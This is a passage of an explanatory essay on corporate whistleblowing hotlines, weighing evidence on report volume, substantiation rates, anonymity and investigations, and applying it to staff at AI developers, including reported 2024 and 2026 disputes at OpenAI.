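Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits. In the earlier version of the study, a company whose use of its reporting system was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how far companies typically lie from the average) had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. The published article also links a higher volume of reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

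The professors' explanation is that every large company has problems, and the number of reports mostly reflects how many of those problems management hears about. A manager who hears about a problem early can fix it before it becomes a lawsuit. Welch told Corporate Board Member that a company can easily cut its reports by changing the hotline's number and telling nobody, but that doesn't fix the problems.

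Companies with more reports have fewer lawsuits, which supports this explanation. If report volume only measured how much was going wrong, those companies would have more lawsuits. Misconduct may increase both reports and lawsuits, but some stronger effect outweighs this.

But the hotline may not be what reduces lawsuits, for much the same reason as in ACFE's comparison of organisations with and without one. Companies with decent managers may get more complaints, because staff trust those managers, and also face fewer lawsuits. If so, a company that doubled its reports with a poster campaign would see no change in its lawsuits. The professors controlled for size, industry, governance and other measurable differences, but nobody has a good measure of whether managers listen. Looking at lawsuits in later years only partly rules out the possibility that lawsuits changed how many people reported,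 because a company's habits last for years.

The study does improve on ACFE's comparison in one way, because all these companies had a reporting system and differed in how much they used it.

### Second-hand reports

Using the same data, Stubben and Welch report that managers were 47.7 per cent more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one (*Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). Many compliance officers, by contrast, discount a report from someone who did not see the misconduct.

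Welch, in the finance magazine CFO, defined a second-hand reporter as someone who was told about the conduct, overheard it, or accidentally found a document or file. The engineer who opened an empty results folder fits the definition, since she did not see anyone skip the test. Among reports where the source of the information was known, 44 per cent came from people directly involved, 21 per cent from witnesses, and just under 15 per cent from second-hand reporters.

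The direction of the difference between second-hand and first-hand reports is more certain than its size. The 47.7 per cent figure could refer to probability or to odds, the ratio of confirmed to unconfirmed reports. If investigators confirm 40 per cent of first-hand reports, they would confirm 59 per cent of second-hand ones if the figure refers to probability, and about 50 per cent if it refers to odds. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) gives a considerably larger difference, describing second-hand reports over the same period as "nearly twice as likely" to be substantiated.

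Welch and Stubben offer two explanations for why second-hand reports are substantiated more often than first-hand ones. First-hand reporters often complain about something that happened to them, and some of these complaints are petty, whereas few people pass on somebody else's petty complaint. People with direct knowledge of serious misconduct may also keep quiet because they took part in it or fear the consequences, which leaves a bystander as the only source. Second-hand reports are also more often about accounting or business integrity, while first-hand reports are more often about harassment and discrimination, which investigators find harder to confirm.

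Later experiments suggest another possible explanation. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, found that managers tended to suspect first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest, but assumed that people pass on second-hand concerns only when they are legitimate. Managers who trust a report more may investigate it harder or accept weaker evidence for it. This could account for some of the higher substantiation rate of second-hand reports, even if they are no more accurate.

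That problem goes well beyond second-hand reports. The company itself decides which reports count as "substantiated", and no outsider checks its decisions. All the rates in this section therefore measure what companies were willing and able to confirm, and they are likely to be furthest from the truth when the accused is senior.

### One database behind both sources

NAVEX sells hotlines, so it benefits when companies believe that reports are credible and that heavy hotline use is a good sign. Stubben and Welch are university researchers who published in an academic journal, but NAVEX supplied their data, which cover its customers from 2004 to 2017. If those customers label their cases badly, the error affects both the academic study and NAVEX's yearly benchmark. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

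NAVEX also republishes the professors' popular articles, which can describe the findings less precisely. In *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, Welch (2020) gives the sample as roughly 5,000 public companies, while the journal article reports just over 1,000.

Safecall's *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) provides a partial check on NAVEX's data. It covers about 1,200 organisations with more than six million employees in total, all clients of the British hotline firm. Safecall competes with NAVEX and has the same commercial interest in hotlines, but its data are separate.

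| | NAVEX, 2025 | Safecall, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 4,052 | about 1,200 |
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 (median) | 0.27 (average) |
| Anonymous reports | 55% (median) | 56% |
| Substantiation rate | 44% (median) | none published |

The sixfold difference in volume is mostly due to how reports are counted. Safecall includes only reports made through its own phone line and website, while many of NAVEX's customers log complaints from every source. NAVEX also drops organisations with very few reports. The anonymous shares are nearly identical, but Safecall separately classes 19 per cent of its reports as "semi-anonymous", an option that protects the reporter's identity but lets the employer follow up. Only 25 per cent of Safecall's reports were fully named.

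Safecall cannot confirm NAVEX's substantiation rates, but one of its clients and its managing director describe the same pattern. Debbie King, head of whistleblowing at Royal Mail, told Safecall that reports about human-resources matters can be harder to investigate and tend to have lower substantiation rates. Safecall's managing director writes that anonymous reports are less likely to lead to meaningful outcomes. These are the opinions of people in the business and do not independently measure substantiation rates.

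Safecall's breakdown by industry is more directly useful for AI developers. Technology companies had one report per 1,000 employees, tied with pharmaceutical companies for the lowest rate among 28 sectors. The nuclear industry had one per 300. At the technology rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would receive five reports a year through its external line, and two or three would be about human resources if they followed Safecall's usual mix. Safecall warns that the sector figures measure use of the service, not misconduct. Few reports may mean that staff raise concerns directly with colleagues, or that they do not raise them at all.

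### Why a high rate can be a bad sign

A high substantiation rate can be a sign of well-informed staff and effective investigations, as NAVEX treats it, but a company can also have a high rate because its staff report few problems.

Suppose that one company receives 100 reports and confirms 44, while another of the same size receives 20 and confirms 16. The second has a higher rate, 80 per cent against 44, but has found 28 fewer problems. Its staff might report only when they have documentary proof, because they have seen what happens to people who turn out to be wrong. Or its managers might log only the strongest complaints. A company that confirms 20 of 60 anonymous reports and 20 of 40 named ones could raise its rate from 40 to 50 per cent by refusing anonymous reports, but it could lose up to half its findings.

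Definitions can also raise the substantiation rate. A company that accepts only reports of written policy breaches will confirm a larger share of them than one that also accepts concerns about culture or judgement. The rate also rises if a company counts an allegation as substantiated when only a minor part of it was right. If an engineer reported that her team had skipped a test and that her manager had hidden this, such a company would count the report as substantiated even if it confirmed only the skipped test.

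A low substantiation rate is ambiguous too. NAVEX warns that a case closed on the day it arrives has often gone to another department and is still under investigation there, so the hotline's record may not show how it ended. The rate would be more informative alongside the number of confirmed reports per 100 employees. A company with NAVEX's median report volume and median substantiation rate would confirm roughly 0.7 reports per 100 employees a year.

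### Traits of reports that hold up

Compliance advice tends to describe the ideal report as specific, checkable, recent and tied to a known rule. The hotline data support some of these criteria better than others.

The best-supported explanation for why some types of report are substantiated more often is that they are easier to check, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies scored reports for checkability. The types near the top of NAVEX's table tend to leave records, as missing stock, a leaked file or a share purchase does. Retaliation, discrimination and bribery are near the bottom, and confirming them means establishing somebody's motive or uncovering a deal that both sides want to hide.

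A rule against the conduct is probably necessary for a report to be substantiated, since an investigator needs some standard for calling the conduct wrong, but even a clear rule is far from sufficient. The law bans retaliation, discrimination and bribery, and investigators still confirm only a minority of those allegations. Reports in NAVEX's "other" category, which fit none of its headings, had the lowest median substantiation rate, at 36 per cent, so it may help if an allegation matches a recognised kind of wrong.

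The evidence on the value of detail is mixed. SHRM warns that investigators cannot thoroughly investigate an anonymous tip that has too little detail if the sender does not answer questions. Yet second-hand reports contain less detail than first-hand ones and are substantiated more often. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, add that reports with few details were particularly useful in avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that some people send a few lines to see who will respond, and give the full story only in conversation. Lack of detail in a first message is therefore a poor reason to close a case, at least when investigators can reach the sender.

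Detailed reports can also be misleading. Some of Safecall's clients have noticed staff using AI tools to write their reports, which can sound polished and confident without saying what the person meant. Safecall bases this on conversations with clients and has no count of such reports.

The remaining factor, recency, is inferred from how memory and records work. The comparison between categories does not support it, and testing it properly would require substantiation rates for early and late reports of the same kind.

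The engineer's report does well on most of this. It concerns a test that either ran or did not, the company keeps logs, and a missing test would breach the company's own safety framework. At three weeks, the report is later than the median, but the logs should still show whether the test ran. None of NAVEX's 24 types covers a missing AI safety test. The nearest are product quality and safety, with a substantiation rate of 69 per cent, and a catch-all for breaches of industry-specific rules, with 60 per cent. Either rate would be encouraging if someone in the company agreed to treat the report as one of that type.

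## Whether anonymity brings in more reports

More than half of the reports at the median NAVEX customer are anonymous, but that doesn't show how many the company would have missed without an anonymous option. Some senders would have given their names instead, and others would have kept quiet. Hotline records can't separate the two groups because they show only what people did with the options they had. Experimenters can better estimate how many reports anonymity adds by offering an anonymous channel to some people and not to others.

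### The reporter's decision

The engineer who found the empty results folder will report it if what she expects to achieve outweighs what she expects to lose:

p × B > q × C + k

On the left, p is the chance that her report changes something, and B is how much that change matters to her. On the right, q is the chance that someone identifies and punishes her, C is how much the punishment would harm her, and k is the burden of reporting whatever happens, such as the time it takes and the discomfort of accusing colleagues.

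Anonymity lowers q, though by less if colleagues can guess the author from the content of the report. It may also lower p, because investigators confirm a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 100, C is 150 and k is 10, and that she reports only if pB is greater than qC + k. For a signed report, she puts p at 50 per cent and q at 30 per cent, so pB is 50, qC + k is 55, and she stays silent. For an anonymous report, she puts p at 33 per cent and q at 10 per cent, so pB is 33, qC + k is 25, and she reports. But if she suspects that the company ignores unsigned reports and puts p at 20 per cent, pB falls to 20 and she stays silent.

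These are her own estimates and may be wrong. A company with an excellent investigator will still hear nothing from staff who believe their reports go to their managers.

Anonymity also does little to persuade people who keep quiet for reasons other than fear. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (Krügel and Uhl, 2023) cites a European Commission survey in which 81 per cent of people who had witnessed corruption did not report it. A third of those who kept quiet, or about 27 per cent of all witnesses, gave fear of retaliation as their main reason. If an anonymous channel had persuaded all of them to report, the reporting rate would have risen from 19 to 46 per cent. That would be a large gain, but more than half of witnesses would still have said nothing. The survey covered corruption witnessed by the European public, so the split could be quite different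 among engineers with safety concerns.

### New reports and diverted ones

When a company adds an anonymous channel, some people who would have reported under their own names may use it instead, which could make the reporting system less effective overall. Kaplan and Schultz (2007) set out to test this concern in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*. Participants considered three cases of questionable conduct and said how likely they were to report each one through various routes. The experiment varied whether an anonymous channel was available and whether the internal audit department was high or low quality.

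Participants were less likely to use the named routes when an anonymous one existed. The quality of the audit department generally did not affect named reporting, while the route people preferred depended partly on the type of case. An anonymous channel can therefore divert reports from named routes, but that alone doesn't make it a bad idea, because it may also attract people who would otherwise have said nothing.

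How many new reports would make up for the diverted ones can be worked out from NAVEX's substantiation rates. Suppose a company with only named channels receives 30 reports and confirms half of them, or 15. It then opens an anonymous line. Of the 30 people, x switch to the new line, and y people who would have kept quiet now use it too. If investigators confirm a third of anonymous reports, the number of confirmed reports becomes

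(30 − x) ÷ 2 + (x + y) ÷ 3

This is more than 15 when y is greater than x ÷ 2, so the company benefits if it gains more than one new reporter for every two people who switch. If 12 people switch, it needs at least seven new reporters.

The break-even point is probably lower in practice. The calculation assumes that a report is a third less likely to be confirmed when its author withholds her name, but part of the gap between anonymous and named reports may come from differences in what people report. An engineer who switches to reporting anonymously can still name the model, the test and the folder. However, the calculation leaves out the time investigators spend on the extra reports they cannot confirm.

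Another experiment supports the idea that anonymity works by reducing the personal harm people expect from reporting. Zhang, Samuels and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of the Association Between Gender and Reporting Intentions*, found that men and women differed in how much they thought an anonymous channel reduced the personal harm from reporting fraudulent accounts, which helped to explain why their intentions to use the channel differed. Gender made no detectable difference for the named channel.

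Anonymous hotlines also differ from one another, so *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards*, by Kaplan, Pany and colleagues, varied the strength of a hotline's safeguards in an experiment. In the formula, a safeguard lowers q only if the potential reporter knows about it and trusts it.

These experiments asked people whether they would report fraud in a made-up company, where they had no manager to face afterward. Their answers probably exaggerate how many people would actually report, but may still be a fair guide to which channel people prefer.

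### When reporting achieves little

Krügel and Uhl instead measured behaviour in a laboratory game played for real money. Participants played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, which represented colleagues at the same company. In each round, every player chose between a safe option worth 100 points and a risky one worth up to 150, with each point worth one euro cent. Every risky choice carried a 0.3 per cent chance of wiping out all three players' earnings. This loss represented the damage to a company when an outsider discovers misconduct.

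After each round, the players saw what the others had chosen. In the main version of the game, they could give up 10 points to report a colleague who had taken the risky option. The experimenters took the 50-point bonus from a reported player only half the time, to imitate a company that punishes misconduct mildly and unreliably. The reported player learned that someone had reported her but not who, and the reporter did not have to fear retaliation.

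Two other versions had no reporting system. In one, the risky option always earned 150 points. In the other, it earned 100 or 150 with equal probability, as if managers noticed all misconduct themselves but punished it half-heartedly.

Almost nobody used the reporting system, and players chose the risky option more often with it than without it. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the system weakened people's own motivation to behave well. Misconduct spread quickly within groups that had no reporting system or didn't use it. But when the experimenters made punishment severe and certain, players reported one another and misconduct fell substantially.

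The game in effect sets q to zero, so fear cannot have stopped these players from reporting. Because p × B was close to zero and reporting lost them a fixed 10 points, it wasn't worth doing, however well the system protected them.

The payoffs make this result less surprising. A player earned roughly 1,000 to 1,500 points over the whole game, so one more risky choice by a colleague lowered her expected score by 3 to 4.5 points. She would have recovered the points she gave up to report only if the report prevented at least three such choices. The risky option even benefited the group on average, since its 50-point bonus exceeded the three players' combined expected loss of at most about 13.5 points, and some participants may not have thought of it as wrongdoing. An engineer who believes that an untested model could help criminals attack hospitals has a much larger B, so the experiment probably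 understates how willing she would be to report. The finding that applies more readily outside the experiment is that even perfect anonymity may bring in almost no reports if people expect little to happen.

Many employees expect their company to do little about misconduct. Krügel and Uhl cite surveys by the accounting firm Ernst & Young in which only 35 to 45 per cent of respondents worldwide believed their company had penalised people for breaching its standards of conduct. In the Asia-Pacific region, 49 per cent thought senior managers would ignore unethical behaviour to meet revenue targets.

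Some hotlines don't work. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes contacted nearly 250 companies about alleged cases of falsified accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. According to Krügel and Uhl, he met at least one obstacle in 20 per cent of cases, such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email or a link to the wrong web page. One person who answered the phone did not know that the number was the company's hotline. People who are nervous about reporting may not try again after such a failure.

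### Whether staff at AI developers trust their channels

There is little good data on whether anonymity brings in more reports. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the interviewees did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap.

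One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable asking about the company's procedures. Another expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Rules against retaliation are least able to prevent subtle punishment of this kind.

According to at least one former insider, the company automatically informed managers when someone took its training on whistleblowing. If so, an employee could mark herself as a possible whistleblower before she had reported anything. Suppose six people could have known about the missing test and only one of them took the course that month. Even if the web form fully protected her identity, her manager would probably suspect her.

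AIWI gives no sample size or percentages for these findings. It also campaigns for stronger protections, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. The interviews are good evidence that distrust exists at these companies, but they can't show how common it is.

Informing staff about a reporting channel will not necessarily make them more willing to use it. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, which it has since expanded. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI praises the changes but thinks that well-informed employees may still avoid the channel unless OpenAI settles doubts about the channel's independence and whether the company's promises are enforceable. AIWI considers this most likely for reports about senior leaders or catastrophic risks, which are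 the reports that matter most. Employees who read the policy closely may see more reasons for caution than those who haven't read it.

AIWI also warns that reporting internally may raise the risk of retaliation, citing research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show a higher risk, because if nine in ten whistleblowers start by reporting internally, they would make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if going to a regulator were equally dangerous. Most do seem to start internally, since AIWI notes that three-quarters of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise their concerns inside the company.

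### Equity and exit agreements

Employees of AI developers can have an unusual amount of money at stake. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, even though this put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

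An exit agreement of this kind limits what people say after they leave, so it doesn't stop a current employee from using an internal tip channel. But it may affect her decision, because she can infer from it how the company treats critics and how much she could lose. If she has $2 million at stake and sees a 10 per cent chance that reporting will cost her all of it, her expected loss is $200,000. If anonymity cuts that chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $20,000, which is still a lot to accept for a benefit that goes mostly to strangers.

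In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

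The signatories asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" that would let staff raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. In the formula, verifiable anonymity lowers staff's own estimate of q, and a recipient outside management raises p when management is the problem. Thirteen people willing to sign an open letter cannot speak for thousands of colleagues, but they had worked at the companies and knew the agreements they were complaining about.

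Staff also draw conclusions from who gets fired. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on its safety team, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which cites the technology news site The Information. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell whether either dismissal was justified, and most remaining employees probably can't either.

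### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang had co-led the programme that prepared OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

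OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI responded the next day. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and gave no details of what each person had done.

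In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer the allegations one by one. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, the company was still writing its internal policies during the work, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

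Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes out. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". In the letter, the researchers say he coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

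Wang's case concerns an executive's email account. She says the company gave her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

All three deny being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. They point out that the article undermined their own work on limits that several companies could agree to. They also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

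The two accounts conflict most directly on the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that the norms for working with outsiders shifted and that the company dismissed them in October for conduct it had accepted in September. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general rule on sensitive information but no settled practice for sharing it with METR. The written policies and the messages themselves would settle much of this, but OpenAI has published neither, possibly for good reasons such as confidentiality or potential litigation. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct favourably. Koch, who takes their side, leads AIWI, so his article is not independent of AIWI's findings.

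Neither side has mentioned an anonymous report, and none is publicly known to have played a part in the dismissals. Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside organisations under their own names as part of their work, and Wang says she reported her own mistake. An anonymous channel would have hidden none of this, so the case cannot show whether OpenAI's channel protects the people who use it.

It could still affect how colleagues judge the risk of reporting, even if they are not sure the researchers are right. Suppose an OpenAI engineer would put the chance of punishment for raising a concern at 5 per cent if the company's account is accurate and at 25 per cent if the researchers' account is. If she finds the two equally believable, she will put it at 15 per cent. Wang says she owned up promptly and still lost her job, which may discourage people from admitting mistakes that a safety team would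 want to hear about.

The letter describes former colleagues as already "afraid to speak", and Wang expects more people to lose their jobs if employees do not take a stand. Employees had been quite open before, since the letter also notes that 394 at OpenAI had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition calling for tools to control the pace of AI development. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than accusing one's own manager, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many people would openly accuse theirs.

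The chilling effect is plausible but unmeasured. According to AIWI, no major AI developer publishes figures on how well its reporting system works, so outsiders cannot compare the number of reports at OpenAI before and after October. Even that comparison could mislead, because anonymous reports would also rise if staff who used to raise concerns openly in meetings became more afraid and moved to the anonymous line.

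## What investigators lose when the reporter is unknown

An anonymous line may bring in a report that nobody would have signed, but investigators then have to work without the person who knows most about it. If the engineer who found the empty results folder had given her name, they could have started by talking to her, but instead they have only what she chose to write.

### An investigation without a name

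An anonymous reporter might write that a model's cyberattack test never ran because the results folder is empty. An investigator would want to ask her whether staff sometimes save results elsewhere, whether the folder ever held any files, who told the team it could start using the model, and whether she took a screenshot. She could answer in ten minutes. If investigators can't reach her, they have to get the answers from logs and her colleagues. One of those colleagues may have skipped the test, and would learn from the questions that somebody had complained.

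A name would also let investigators check whether the reporter was in a position to know. If six people can open the folder described in an unsigned report, the report could come from one of them or from someone in another department who heard about the folder at lunch. A second-hand report may still be true, since companies confirm second-hand reports more often than first-hand ones, but investigators would want to find the person the reporter heard it from.

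Investigators also can't judge an anonymous reporter's motives. Young's (2015) doctoral dissertation, *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, lists the reporter's status, integrity and motives among the things that anonymity hides from investigators. Knowing the motive helps investigators decide what to double-check, because someone in a dispute with the accused is more likely to leave out facts in his favour. Motive is a poor guide to whether a report is true, though, since an employee who resents her manager may also have watched him more closely than anyone else.

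The most serious loss is a witness. This may not matter much for a missing test, because the logs can show whether it ran. It matters a great deal if the manager told the engineer in person to tick the box anyway. If only the two of them were in the room, investigators probably can't confirm the instruction unless she testifies, and then the manager will know who reported him. Investigators can partly avoid this problem when several people know the same thing. They can interview all six people with access to the folder, and the engineer can describe what she knows as an ordinary witness without admitting that she sent the report.

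Anonymity also makes it harder for the company to protect the reporter from retaliation. If her manager guesses that she wrote the report and cuts her bonus, the people handling the case won't notice, because they don't know whose bonus to watch. To complain, she would have to reveal that she was the reporter.

### How often anonymous reporters come back

A two-way anonymous inbox helps only if the reporter logs back in. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 31 per cent of anonymous reporters returned at least once in 2025, up from 26 per cent in 2024 but below the 2019 peak of 36 per cent. A tenth of organisations had return rates of 9 per cent or lower, and another tenth had rates of 53 per cent or higher.

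At a typical organisation, about two-thirds of anonymous reporters send one message and never return. Since 55 per cent of reports there are anonymous, roughly 38 in every 100 reports come from people investigators can never question. This figure is rough because it multiplies two medians that may come from different organisations.

The 31 per cent probably overstates how much conversation takes place, because NAVEX counts anyone who came back even once, including a reporter who logged in the next day, found no message and gave up. Investigators may cause some of the silence by replying late. If an investigator posts a question two weeks after the report arrives, the reporter may have stopped checking after the first week.

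The published figures don't show that replies from anonymous reporters help investigators, though it seems obvious that they would. NAVEX links the rise in follow-ups to a slight increase in the substantiation rate of anonymous reports, yet that rate has barely moved since 2022. A better test would compare anonymous reports whose reporters returned with those whose reporters did not, but NAVEX does not publish that comparison. Anonymous cases take only a few days longer to close than named ones, perhaps because investigators cope well without the reporter or because they run out of leads and stop.

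### The credibility discount

Investigators may also believe an unsigned report less than a signed one that makes the same claim. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described an experiment that appeared to show this among 83 experienced audit committee members. They judged an allegation of false accounts that came from an anonymous source in some versions and a known source in others. An earlier version of the work concluded that committees might fail to investigate anonymous allegations properly.

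The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Bentley University, where James Hunton had worked, found compelling evidence that he had fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Hunton had also produced the data for the audit committee paper and, when asked, did not provide evidence that they were genuine. His co-author, Jacob Rose, requested the retraction. The journal said only that it could not confirm the data, so the paper cannot be used as evidence for its conclusion, which may still be right.

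Better evidence comes from Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), *Chief audit executives' evaluations of whistle-blowing allegations*. Heads of internal audit and their deputies read a report alleging false accounts, from either an anonymous or a known source. They rated the report as significantly less credible when the source was anonymous. This is the same Rose who worked with Hunton, and the study adapted the case they had used, but the participants were different people and the work began as Cynthia Guthrie's doctoral research.

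Guthrie (2008), in *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, describes the experiment in more detail. The 94 participants had worked in internal audit for an average of 13 years. They rated the report and decided how many resources to spend on investigating it, and Guthrie found no significant difference in resources between anonymous and named reports. The participants' comments suggested that they had deliberately put their doubts aside and intended to investigate fully. Several said they would get as much money from the audit committee as the case needed.

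That is encouraging, but with about 47 people reading each kind of report, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in spending. Auditors who know that a researcher will read their answers also have a reason to sound thorough. The allegation was also serious and of a familiar kind, and an unsigned complaint that a team rushes its safety tests might not get the same response.

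Guthrie also varied whether the report would embarrass the auditors. In some versions, the culprit had exploited a serious weakness in controls that internal audit had already evaluated, and participants found those reports less credible. The 2008 summary reports no significant effect on spending, whereas Guthrie and colleagues say the auditors spent more on these allegations. The lower credibility ratings still suggest a risk for AI developers. If the safety team that designed the release checklist also investigates reports that the checklist failed, it may be inclined to doubt them.

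Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, tested whether conversation removes the credibility discount. The experiment comes from Young's dissertation, for which he recruited compliance officers and accounting professionals through their professional associations. He randomly assigned each participant to one of ten versions of a simulated exchange about financial wrongdoing. The versions combined an anonymous or identified whistleblower with one of five patterns of communication, which differed in the number of messages and the amount of information in them.

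When the whistleblower could only send a report, participants found anonymous reports less credible than identified ones. When the investigator and whistleblower could write to each other, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Participants also set aside similar amounts to investigate anonymous and identified reports, as Guthrie's auditors had. Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and the National Whistleblower Center, which has an interest in the result, co-sponsored the study. But both experiments suggest that professionals are more sceptical of anonymous reports and, when asked, say they will investigate them anyway.

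Some scepticism may be reasonable, since investigators confirm a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones. But an investigator who expects little from anonymous reports may close them sooner, confirm fewer of them as a result, and take the low rate as proof that he was right.

### False reports and fairness to the accused

Critics often object that anonymous channels make it easy to accuse people falsely. A compliance practitioner writing in Corporate Compliance Insights (*are your anonymous reporting channels hiding bigger problem*) accepts that anonymity makes it easier to gossip and settle scores as well as to raise honest concerns, but he doesn't regard anonymous reports as generally unreliable. He also describes a complaint signed "James Bond" in a system that did not allow anonymity, which suggests that a company that bans anonymous reports may still get some under invented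 names.

Surveys of companies suggest that malicious reports are a minority:

- EQS's *Nearly 40% of Companies Have Experienced Organizational Misconduct* (2025) puts abusive reports, meaning those intended to damage someone's reputation, at 11 per cent of the total in the United States. The figure for the whole survey was 10 per cent, and EQS says that the share was the same whether or not a company allowed anonymity.
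- FHGR's *Whistleblowing Report 2018* (2018), from a Swiss university of applied sciences, found that 3 per cent of reports were abusive and that companies which accepted anonymous reports did not receive more abusive ones.
- KPMG surveyed 700 German companies, of which 4 per cent said they had received deliberately false or vengeful reports, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Major Study Busts the Myth of the ‘Vengeful Whistleblower’* (2021). This is a share of companies, so it can't be compared directly with the other two figures.

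EQS sells whistleblowing software, and FHGR's *Whistleblowing Report 2021* (2021) lists it as a partner in the university's series, so these sources are not fully independent. The surveys also compare companies that allow anonymity with companies that don't, so they do not show whether, within one company, an anonymous report is more likely to be malicious than a signed one. The companies themselves decide which reports were abusive. To do so they must judge the sender's motive, which is hardest when the sender is unknown. Some malicious anonymous reports are therefore probably recorded as merely unsubstantiated.

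The number of abusive reports can grow even if their share stays constant. If a company receives 100 reports, 10 of them abusive, and gains 50 more by allowing anonymity, it would have 15 abusive reports at the same 10 per cent. The Swiss finding that the number did not rise is therefore more reassuring than a constant share.

If these surveys are roughly right, honest mistakes cause more false accusations than malice does, since investigators fail to confirm more than half of all reports. The engineer, for example, could be mistaken because the test ran on another team's system and someone forgot to copy the results. Her manager would then have done little wrong, but he might still spend a month under investigation.

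Young traces the fairness objection to a 1982 argument by Elliston that anyone accused of misconduct should be able to confront the accuser. The objection is strongest when the case rests on the accuser's word. If investigators find no record of the test in the logs, the manager can challenge the logs, and the identity of the person who reported him makes little difference to his defence. A company can accept anonymous reports and still be fair to the accused if it treats a report as a reason to investigate and bases any finding on evidence that the accused has seen and had a chance to answer. Some true reports will fail under this approach, particularly those about private conversations.

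### Details help investigators and expose the reporter

A reporter can include more detail to make up for some of what investigators lose, but each detail reduces the pool of people who could have written the report. The table shows this for the engineer's report, with invented numbers.

| What the report says | People who could have written it | Where investigators can start |
|---|---|---|
| The company skips safety tests | 300 | Almost nowhere |
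| It skipped one on the newest model | 80 | That model's release checklist |
| The cyberattack test is missing and its results folder is empty | 6 | The test logs, and whoever ticked the box |
| "I found this on Tuesday while sorting old records" | 1 | The same place |

The third row gives investigators most of what they need. The last row adds almost nothing to the investigation and identifies the author, so she should leave it out. A good web form would warn her about this.

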